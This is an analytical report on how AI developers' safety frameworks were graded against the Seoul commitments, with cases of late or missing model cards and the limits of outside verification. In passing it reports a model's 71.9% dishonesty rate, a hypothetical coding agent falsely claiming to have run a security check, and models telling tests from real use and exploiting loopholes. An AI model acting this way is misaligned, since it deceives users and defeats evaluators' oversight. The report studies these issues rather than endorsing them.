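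- Risk identification covers how a company looks for the ways its models could cause a catastrophe.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and how it turns that into thresholds it can measure.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can object to them and who audits the process.

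Within each dimension, the criteria that the researchers considered more important carry more weight.

Each criterion has seven possible marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it and 25% if it covers it partially, with few details. It gets 50% for an adequate treatment with important gaps and 100% for the best practice one could hope for. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought that the difference between writing nothing and almost nothing mattered, and that finer distinctions in the middle would have been guesswork.

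One researcher marked the first three dimensions and another marked governance. Two others then reviewed the marks for consistency, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This procedure should catch careless errors, but it is weaker evidence that a different team would have reached the same marks, since the reviewers were colleagues who had already seen the first scores. The study prints the reasoning for each mark, usually with the framework passage it is based on, so readers can check any of the 780 marks.

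SaferAI graded only the frameworks. In an earlier round in 2024, it had also considered model cards and research papers, which favoured large companies because they publish more. The narrower approach suits the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised frameworks. It also means a company with thorough model cards but a thin framework gets a low score.

### The scores

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
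|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
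| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

On the marking scale, a company that dealt adequately with every subject but left important gaps in each would score 50%. Anthropic scored well below that, at 34%, and the median company's score fell between the marks for a bare acknowledgement and a partial treatment. These scores don't measure how much risk a company had removed or how many of its own rules it followed.

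Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks received almost the same overall grade but had different strengths. OpenAI's was better at identifying risks and deciding how serious they were, while Anthropic's was stronger on governance. On one criterion, Anthropic received the study's only perfect score and OpenAI received 0%. Anthropic had committed to repeat its tests both at fixed intervals and whenever it had increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount.

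### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company could score if it matched the highest mark that any of the twelve companies had earned on each criterion. Using the usual weights, this score, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54%.

Among the governance criteria, having a senior executive who oversees risk management carries the same weight as having a committee that advises management on risk.

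| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Advisory committee on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 42.5% | 45% | 82.5% |

Anthropic and OpenAI each average less than 50%. But a company that copied both Anthropic's officer role and OpenAI's committee would score 82.5%.

The overall ceiling, which takes the highest mark on each criterion, is three times the median. Stelling and colleagues infer that low scores may reflect what companies chose to adopt more than what was feasible. This seems broadly right, with two reservations. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark came from outside the five companies that the study treats as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models may find it easy to promise annual audits or a risk committee if it doubts that those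 promises will ever be tested. The method also raises the ceiling a little, because a researcher who keeps only the highest of twelve marks on a criterion is more likely to keep one that was too generous than one that was too harsh.

The industry as a whole also did poorly. Even a hypothetical company that combined the best passages from all twelve documents would score only just over half the maximum.

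### What the frameworks left out

Almost no company promised to look for dangers it had not already thought of. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for this, and Amazon, G42 and Nvidia scored 10% or less. Amazon earned its marks by writing that its red-teamers help in "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities", which hardly commits it to anything. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the company dropped it from the April 2025 version. A company that tests only for the dangers on its list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, could miss an unexpected one until it caused harm.

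No company scored even 25% for stating its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to impose on society. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies set a limit like this, and they instead used words like "severe" and "acceptable", much as the Seoul text had. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can work out how good a company's safeguards have to be. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it described fairly clearly the outcomes it wanted to prevent.

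Plans for keeping control of a highly capable model were weaker still. The median mark for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its model was safe, but gave no plan for doing so. Some of this vagueness is honest, as Stelling and colleagues accept, because researchers do not yet know how to solve the problem. But a company can say which results it needs, and by what level of capability, before the research is finished. Companies could earn credit for that kind of plan under the criteria, but hardly any had one.

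Companies were much more precise about security, where they could borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon scored 74% for the measures that protect its model weights. The highest score for safeguards against misuse of a released model was 40%.

Companies also scored poorly on the stopping rule, the strongest of the Seoul commitments. The highest score for a policy on pausing when safeguards fall short was 50%, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received. Google DeepMind and Naver got 10%, and Cohere got zero. Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave the decision open until it has to be made. OpenAI's framework gives its leadership the final say, including the power to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Someone has to make that decision, but unless the framework states the basis for it, outsiders have little to hold the company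 to.

In banks and nuclear power stations, some of the people who assess risks do not answer to the people who profit from taking them. The frameworks contained few arrangements like this. Eight companies scored 0% for an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic had a dedicated one, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer makes the decisions or is meant to challenge them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it subjects its framework to the audits it already runs. Board committee oversight was also rare, though OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for it.

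### Revisions that weakened the promises

xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions while the study was under way, and both lost marks as a result.

By August 2025, xAI had replaced its February draft framework with a finished version that was weaker in some respects. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The finished version said only that the company "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but now said only that it may do so.

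Google DeepMind made its thresholds harder to measure. For models that speed up AI research, version 2.0 of its framework gave progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of what would count. Version 3.0 mentioned only a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", without a figure or a period. The company also stopped naming the three internal councils that would oversee decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". It said for the first time that, when deciding whether to deploy a model, it could consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

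Other companies had made similar changes earlier. OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, and it removed a commitment to hold safety drills. Anthropic relaxed its standard for security against compromised insiders a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the model that required the standard.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company may have made these edits because it learned that its old wording was unworkable, or may have shortened the public text while its staff carried on as before. METR's lists of the risks that each framework covers show that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation between March and December 2025, so its revision did not only weaken the framework. OpenAI removed persuasion and nuclear and radiological weapons from its list.

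The lack of explanation is harder to defend, because without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot tell a correction from a retreat. Companies can provide such a record, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. Weakening a framework without explaining why also arguably breaks the Seoul commitment, which requires a public explanation, even if the change itself was sensible.

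### Whether the standard was too demanding

A company could fairly object to being graded by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their safety practices, often after accidents. The first AI safety framework dates from 2023. Some of the criteria may not suit AI, and others may not be possible to meet yet. On this view, the median score of 18% mainly reflects how young the field is.

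Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. They expected low scores from a young field, and they treat the criteria as goals rather than a minimum that every framework should already meet. But they doubt that AI companies can safely learn from accidents the way airlines did. An air crash is terrible but limited, and investigators can study it before the next flight, whereas an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control might leave no chance to learn from it.

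The field's youth excuses low marks for risk analysis much better than low marks for governance. For governance, the peer ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, a gap of 55 points. Risk committees and internal auditors have existed for a long time, and companies can appoint them without any scientific breakthrough. For risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a given model will lead to a catastrophe, so low marks there reflect the state of the science as much as the companies' work.

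### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in their notes on the company.

The help could have raised G42's score even if the marking was fair, because an adviser who knows the marking scheme can suggest what earns marks. G42's scores fit this explanation. It earned 90% for a management risk committee, which no other company had, and 90% for promising annual external audits. Both are fairly easy to write into a document if someone suggests them. G42 scored lower on substance, with its loosely worded thresholds for biological and cyber threats getting 25% for clarity, the same as Amazon's and half of what Anthropic's received.

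The connection matters for G42's rank but hardly for the overall results. Without G42, the median would still be 18% and the peer ceiling would fall by about a point and a half. A cautious reader can disregard G42's third place.

### Why graders rank the same companies differently

Meta scored just above Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study. The Future of Life Institute, whose Winter 2025 index also graded safety practices outside the frameworks, ranked Google DeepMind above Meta.

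Part of the difference comes from the evidence each grader used. The institute's index also covers areas such as lobbying and support for technical safety research. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of research, but this could not raise its grade in a study based only on frameworks.

The ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind also depends on how the four dimensions are weighted. Meta did better on identification, analysis and governance, and Google DeepMind did better on treatment. With equal weights, Meta leads by less than one point. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and each of the others for 20%, Google DeepMind would lead by about 21.8% to 21.0%. Both sets of weights are reasonable, though someone who thinks safeguards matter more than governance would probably prefer the second.

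Graders can also agree about what a passage says and still value it differently. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and asks whether a model would make them possible, whereas most companies start from a list of dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds among the companies it graded, but thought the point at which Meta would act was too high. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta their highest mark for describing the outcomes it would not accept. Meta's grade here depends on whether the grader gives more weight to a clear aim or to early action.

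Meta's framework also does not address loss of control. Google DeepMind's has two levels for it, based on how well a model can reason about pursuing goals of its own. This difference might decide the ranking for a grader chiefly worried about loss of control but hardly matter to one chiefly worried about misuse.

Alaga and colleagues anticipated these difficulties when they proposed their grading rubric in 2024. They warned that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, so scores might be inconsistent, and that only a limited number of people could credibly do the grading. The two versions of the SaferAI study provide a small example of such inconsistency. In December the researchers gave Meta 75% and OpenAI 25% for their policies on pausing development. In the revision they gave both companies 50%, although neither had changed its framework during the study. The new scores for this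 one criterion were enough to move Meta out of first place in risk analysis.

Overall scores depend on the grader even more than rankings do. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored six companies' policies against 42 practices set out by the British government. The best company reached 82%, more than twice Anthropic's score in the SaferAI study. The gap reflects different standards more than any decline in the companies over two years. The British list described practices already emerging in AI, whereas SaferAI started from the practices of much older industries. Percentages from different studies therefore cannot be compared.

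Some conclusions hold despite these disagreements. The Midas Project and SaferAI both rated Anthropic highest, though neither thought its framework was very good. A few debatable marks also can't explain the gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8%. A one-point gap, such as the one between Meta and Google DeepMind, should not be treated as meaningful.

### METR's comparison without grades

In December 2025 METR examined the same twelve documents, repeating its March check for nine common elements. Both editions quote the relevant passages without grading anyone, and together they show how the contents changed between the summits.

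| Element | Frameworks containing it, March 2025 | Frameworks containing it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of testing | 9 | 9 |
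| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Plan for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

By METR's count, the twelve frameworks contained 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%, by December. The average score in the SaferAI study was 19%. Both figures can be right, because METR recorded whether a subject appeared and SaferAI judged how well the company had dealt with it.

METR, for example, credits OpenAI, Meta and Amazon with saying when they will test their models, and testing before deployment is one of the things it looks for. SaferAI gave all three 0% for frequency because it wanted a schedule for repeating the tests as models and techniques improve. Repeat tests matter because a model that is harmless at release can become more dangerous once users connect it to better tools, and a single test before launch would not catch that.

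METR's comparison is the better guide to which topics companies have agreed to cover in their frameworks. It shows that nine of the twelve had capability thresholds and all twelve had at least some form of accountability. It also lets readers judge the wording for themselves and avoids arguments over how to weight a total score. But it can record progress where a grader sees decline. METR credited xAI's finished framework with one more element than the draft, while Stelling and colleagues, comparing the same two texts, lowered xAI's marks for outside testing, external audit and sharing information with the authorities.

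## Whether companies acted on their documents and disclosed it

SaferAI's scores and METR's comparison cover what companies wrote, not whether they followed it. In paragraph VI, the signatories also promised to follow it, so a company with an excellent threshold still breaks its promise if it ignores that threshold.

Outsiders can see when a company released a model, whether it published a model card and what results the card contains. They usually can't see whether testing ended before the decision to release, how hard the testers tried, or whether anyone inside argued for a delay. The stopping rule is the hardest promise to check, because a company that shelves a dangerous model may never announce that the model existed. Most known disputes are therefore about companies that released a model and published its safety documents late or not at all.

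### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while saying the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still no card a week later.

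TIME later reported that on 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the delay by saying the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run tests and would publish a model card covering them at the production launch. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google published the first card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. In that document, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

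On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, in which 60 parliamentarians accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group's volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures, so the number of signatories reflects the campaign's reach more than expert opinion on the Seoul text.

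The signatories said Google had broken paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say for each release who tested the model and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other third parties had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

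Google has a decent defence on timing, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for a model card and the company eventually published a substantial one. Calling the model "experimental" is a much weaker defence, because the label doesn't change the risks of letting anyone online use it.

The complaint under paragraph VIII is stronger. For the first month, Google did not say publicly who outside the company had tested the model. It then mentioned outside testers without naming them, and it confirmed the British institute's role only in August, although journalists had asked in April. A statement in April that no government had tested the model before release would have been a complete answer under paragraph VIII.

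The delay is also evidence about testing, because companies promised in paragraph I to assess a model before deploying it. If Google had finished its evaluations by 25 March, the almost five-week wait for detailed results is a little odd. Some tests may have been unfinished, but the dates alone can't show that, because a slow legal review or a low priority on writing up the results would produce the same gap. Google also says it ran the tests before release.

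### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for customers of its cloud service. xAI also published no model card at launch, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results, Nolan reported. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

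The promise at issue was the Seoul text's general commitment to report publicly on what a model can do and how people should not use it, and to be open about risk assessments. Critics could not hold xAI to the similar promise in the 2023 White House agreement because xAI had not joined it.

It is harder to show that xAI broke its own framework. In July the company had only its February draft, which applied only to models not yet in development (xAI, 2025). It is not publicly known whether Grok 4 was already in development in February. If it was, xAI had no framework for its most powerful model. Otherwise the draft applied, but its wording was tentative.

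xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, which is 42 days after the release and the same day as the finished framework. (On 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, apparently having missed it.) This was xAI's first model card, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, so the company had released every earlier Grok model without one.

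A model card published on the day of release can matter to buyers, because most can't run safety tests themselves. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its customers, tested it and found it less aligned than the other models it evaluated and sold in the same way. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on tests of jailbreaking, in which users try to get around a model's refusals.

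xAI's disclosure has improved since. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the company reports testing that model before deployment, in line with its finished framework. On an undated web page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, it says that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models.

### A model over xAI's own limit

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, a model that writes software, is the clearest known case of a signatory departing from its own framework. The framework, which xAI had finished within the previous week, allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK test was below 50%. The rate in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, was 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

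xAI gave two reasons in the card, both of which the post quotes. The model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The second reason sits awkwardly with another passage in the same card, where xAI accepts that the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model. Honesty also matters in a coding agent, which might report that it had run a security check when it had skipped it.

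It is less certain whether xAI also broke the Seoul commitments. They require a public explanation for a change of approach, and xAI gave one, although according to the post it never directly acknowledged exceeding its limit. Grok Code Fast 1 may also not count as a frontier model, since xAI described it as weaker than Grok 4 in the abilities that matter most for misuse.

Critics could catch xAI only because it had set a numerical threshold and then published a result that exceeded it. When a company's threshold is vaguer, outsiders have nothing to compare its results with. Counting known breaches therefore tends to penalize companies that make precise promises and report their results, and a company with no known breaches may just have made vaguer promises.

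### Other late or missing reports

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Google's delay was also 22 days. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but Nolan said it was about as brief as Google's first one. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

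OpenAI also said it would not publish a safety report for another model, GPT-4.1, because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The argument is fair under the Seoul text, which covers only frontier models, but it lets the company decide which of its models the promise covers. A new model can also be dangerous in one area, such as hacking, without being the best overall.

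### The White House promises as indirect evidence

The best evidence of how companies behave in general, which a handful of disputes can't show, comes from Wang and colleagues' systematic study of the older White House commitments of 2023. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

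The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The lowest average for any commitment was the 17% for protecting model weights. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, to which Wang and colleagues give zero in the text and full marks in a table.)

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

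The general practices that companies affirmed in Seoul match the White House promises item for item, so the study shows fairly directly how far companies were documenting those practices seven months after the summit. Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments, including Nvidia, which joined later. Readers can separate out their scores from the published tables.

| Measure | All sixteen companies | The ten that also signed in Seoul |
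|---|---|---|
| Average overall score | 53% | 63% |
| Average score for protecting model weights | 17% | 27% |
| Companies scoring zero for protecting weights | 11 | 5 |
| Companies reporting safety evaluations | 5 | 5 |

The Seoul signatories did better than the rest, but half of them had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their model weights. Neither of the two agreements had a monitor or a penalty, so there is little reason to expect companies to take one much more seriously than the other.

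The White House commitments contained no thresholds and no stopping rule, which are the most distinctive parts of the Seoul text, so a high score on them doesn't show whether a company would halt a dangerous model. The evidence also ends six weeks before the Paris deadline and covers only half of the signatories. xAI, Mistral and all three Chinese companies are missing. The missing companies include most of those that never published a framework, so the average for all twenty could well be lower than 63%.

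Another problem is that the scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights, since a full description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

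Some of the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a positive step even when the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The wording of the promises also left room for disagreement. Two researchers scored each company independently and gave the same initial mark in about three-quarters of cases, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

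### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade practice more directly. For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it collected evidence on eight companies up to 8 November 2025, three months before the Delhi summit. The evidence covered 35 indicators in six areas and came from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Eight outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

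The "risk assessment" area comes closest to measuring what companies did, because there the experts judged the tests companies had run on their leading models.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B | A- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | B | B |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C+ | C |
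| xAI | Yes | D | D+ | D | C |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D | D- | D+ | C- |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | D | D+ |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did clearly better than the rest. Among the other companies, having a published framework made little difference to the risk assessment grade. Z.ai had no published framework, but the experts graded its risk assessment slightly above those of Meta and xAI, which both had one. They liked Z.ai's willingness to let outside testers publish their results uncensored. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the commitments, received the same letter grade for risk assessment as Meta and xAI.

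This is weak evidence that frameworks don't change behaviour, because it covers so few companies. But it does suggest that whether a company has published a framework is a poor indicator of how it behaves. The experts also stressed the persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

Even the leading companies had gaps in their testing. The Future of Life Institute reported that no company had run a human uplift trial in that round, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do real harm. Such a trial is about the most direct test of a threshold like Anthropic's for biological and chemical weapons. The institute listed the missing trial among the areas where Anthropic had got worse.

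The grades for information sharing cover more than disclosure. They reflect whether companies report serious incidents and publish the standing instructions they give their models, but also how they lobby on AI laws and whether they endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute itself had issued. Meta's D- is due in large part to its lobbying and its leaders' dismissal of extreme risks. Its D for risk assessment is a better guide to whether it disclosed its safety tests.

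When the institute published its first index in December 2024, two months before the Paris deadline, neither xAI nor Meta had published a safety framework. A year later the experts credited both with "meaningful steps" and gave each a D+ for its framework. The promise made in Seoul may well have helped to produce those documents, but both companies also received a D for risk assessment, which suggests that their testing had not caught up.

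Grades from different editions can't safely be compared much further, because the institute has changed its indicators, its panel and the companies it covers. In the Winter 2025 edition alone, it dropped two indicators, added three and brought in two new experts. In two consecutive editions, however, no company earned more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

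The institute also could not verify companies' claims independently, so it assumed that official reports were truthful, which it called a significant limitation. It could not easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford's CRFM and other universities, measures disclosure alone. It scores thirteen developers on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. The average score in December 2025 was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, tied for last place with 14.

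The fall happened partly because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025, made others stricter and added four companies, most of which did badly. But a harder test alone would not obviously explain why the drops were so uneven. Among the Seoul signatories, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

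IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history, but METR does not count IBM among the companies that have published a safety framework. Much of the index score depends on topics such as training data, computing power and energy use, about which the signatories promised very little in Seoul. A company can therefore score well by being open about how it built a model, without saying what level of risk would make it stop.

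The opposite pattern appears among the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and its members took the top six places in the study of the White House promises. In the transparency index these five all finished in the middle. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. (Klyman and another of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, so the two projects are not fully independent.)

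The index's findings on evaluations matter most for the Seoul commitments. Companies ran a wide range of tests on their main models and usually published the results. But they often said little about their methods, and they gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Only some companies let third parties evaluate their models before release.

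## Whether anyone outside the companies could check

Most public evidence about the signatories' conduct comes from the signatories themselves. They wrote the frameworks and model cards and decided which test results to publish. The Seoul text does not require them to let anyone else check.

### Four kinds of checking

Tarnbrook, the invented company, wrote in its model card that its model had stayed below every threshold, but the company gave no results. Outsiders could try to check that claim by reading Tarnbrook's documents, sending it a questionnaire, testing the model or auditing the company's records.

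By February 2026, outsiders most often checked companies by reading what they published, and METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI all relied on this method. A reader can establish that Tarnbrook has a framework, that it contains a stopping rule, and that the wording has changed since the last version. Readers can also catch a company contradicting itself, as critics did when xAI reported a dishonesty rate above its own limit. But Tarnbrook's sentence contradicts nothing, so a reader can't tell whether it is true. The British government encouraged this kind of scrutiny early on. When seven developers published safety policies before the Bletchley summit, it said publication would "enable public scrutiny of their outputs", according to a statement on the UK Parliament's website.

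A questionnaire goes a little further, because every company answers the same questions, which makes gaps easier to notice. The main example comes from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, which agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD launched its questionnaire on 7 February 2025 and published the first answers, from 19 companies, that April, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

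The questionnaire is voluntary, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the newer version takes three to four hours to complete. In that time a company could describe its safety process but could hardly document it. Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, found that the flexible format encouraged companies to take part but made their reports hard to compare, and recommended stronger verification of the answers. The questions also follow the G7's code rather than the Seoul text, so even a complete and honest report might not show whether a company had kept its Seoul promises.

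*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the OECD's analysis of 20 participating organisations, few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Tarnbrook could therefore describe a safeguard sincerely without knowing whether it works.

A government institute that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the company's description of it. If Tarnbrook's model could guide a novice in making a biological weapon, the institute might discover this and show that the sentence in the model card was false. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, on Parallel Parliament, a website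 that republishes parliamentary questions). Companies take part voluntarily, and the total does not show which signatories gave the institute access before release. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

Testing can reveal weaknesses that a company's documents would never mention. In one exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tried them on AI models. Safeguards against jailbreaking were consistently the weakest of those tested, especially outside English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

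A test result that shows no danger is harder to interpret. In the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. They add that testers often miss flaws, particularly when their access or resources are limited. Even a perfect test of the finished model would not show whether Tarnbrook ran its own tests before deciding to release it.

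An auditor with access to Tarnbrook's internal records could settle that question. The auditor would read the test results, compare their dates with the date managers approved the release, and ask staff whether anyone had argued for a delay. Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews roughly like this.

Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 there were no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their safety frameworks. There was also no established way to validate a developer's decision, before a release, that the remaining risk was acceptable, and the Seoul stopping rule depends on that decision. Some companies may have commissioned audits privately, and G42 promises an annual audit in its framework, but an unpublished audit does not help the public judge the company. An audit would also fall short of full external verification if the company chose which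 records the auditor could see.

### Why a high grade proves little about conduct

Most outside verdicts came from people who could read a company's paperwork but not audit its practice. A company's paperwork can be strong when its practice is poor, or the reverse.

| | Thorough paperwork | Thin paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong practice** | High grade for a careful company | Low grade for a careful company |
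| **Poor practice** | High grade for a careless company | Low grade for a careless company |

Someone who grades companies by their documents can tell how thorough a company's safety framework is, but not how careful the company is. The grader will therefore rank a careless company with a thorough framework above a careful company with a thin one, and won't be able to detect the mistake from the documents.

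Grades still carry some information if careful companies tend to write better documents. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies are careful, and that 40 of those publish thorough frameworks and get high grades, while only 20 of the 50 careless companies do. A high grade then raises the chance that a company is careful from one half to two thirds (40 of 60), and a low grade reduces it to one quarter (10 of 40).

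This information can disappear once companies want better grades, because a careless company will usually find it easier to improve its document than to delay a release. If 40 of the careless companies also publish thorough frameworks, a company with a high grade is as likely to be careless as careful, so readers can't learn anything about its conduct from the grade.

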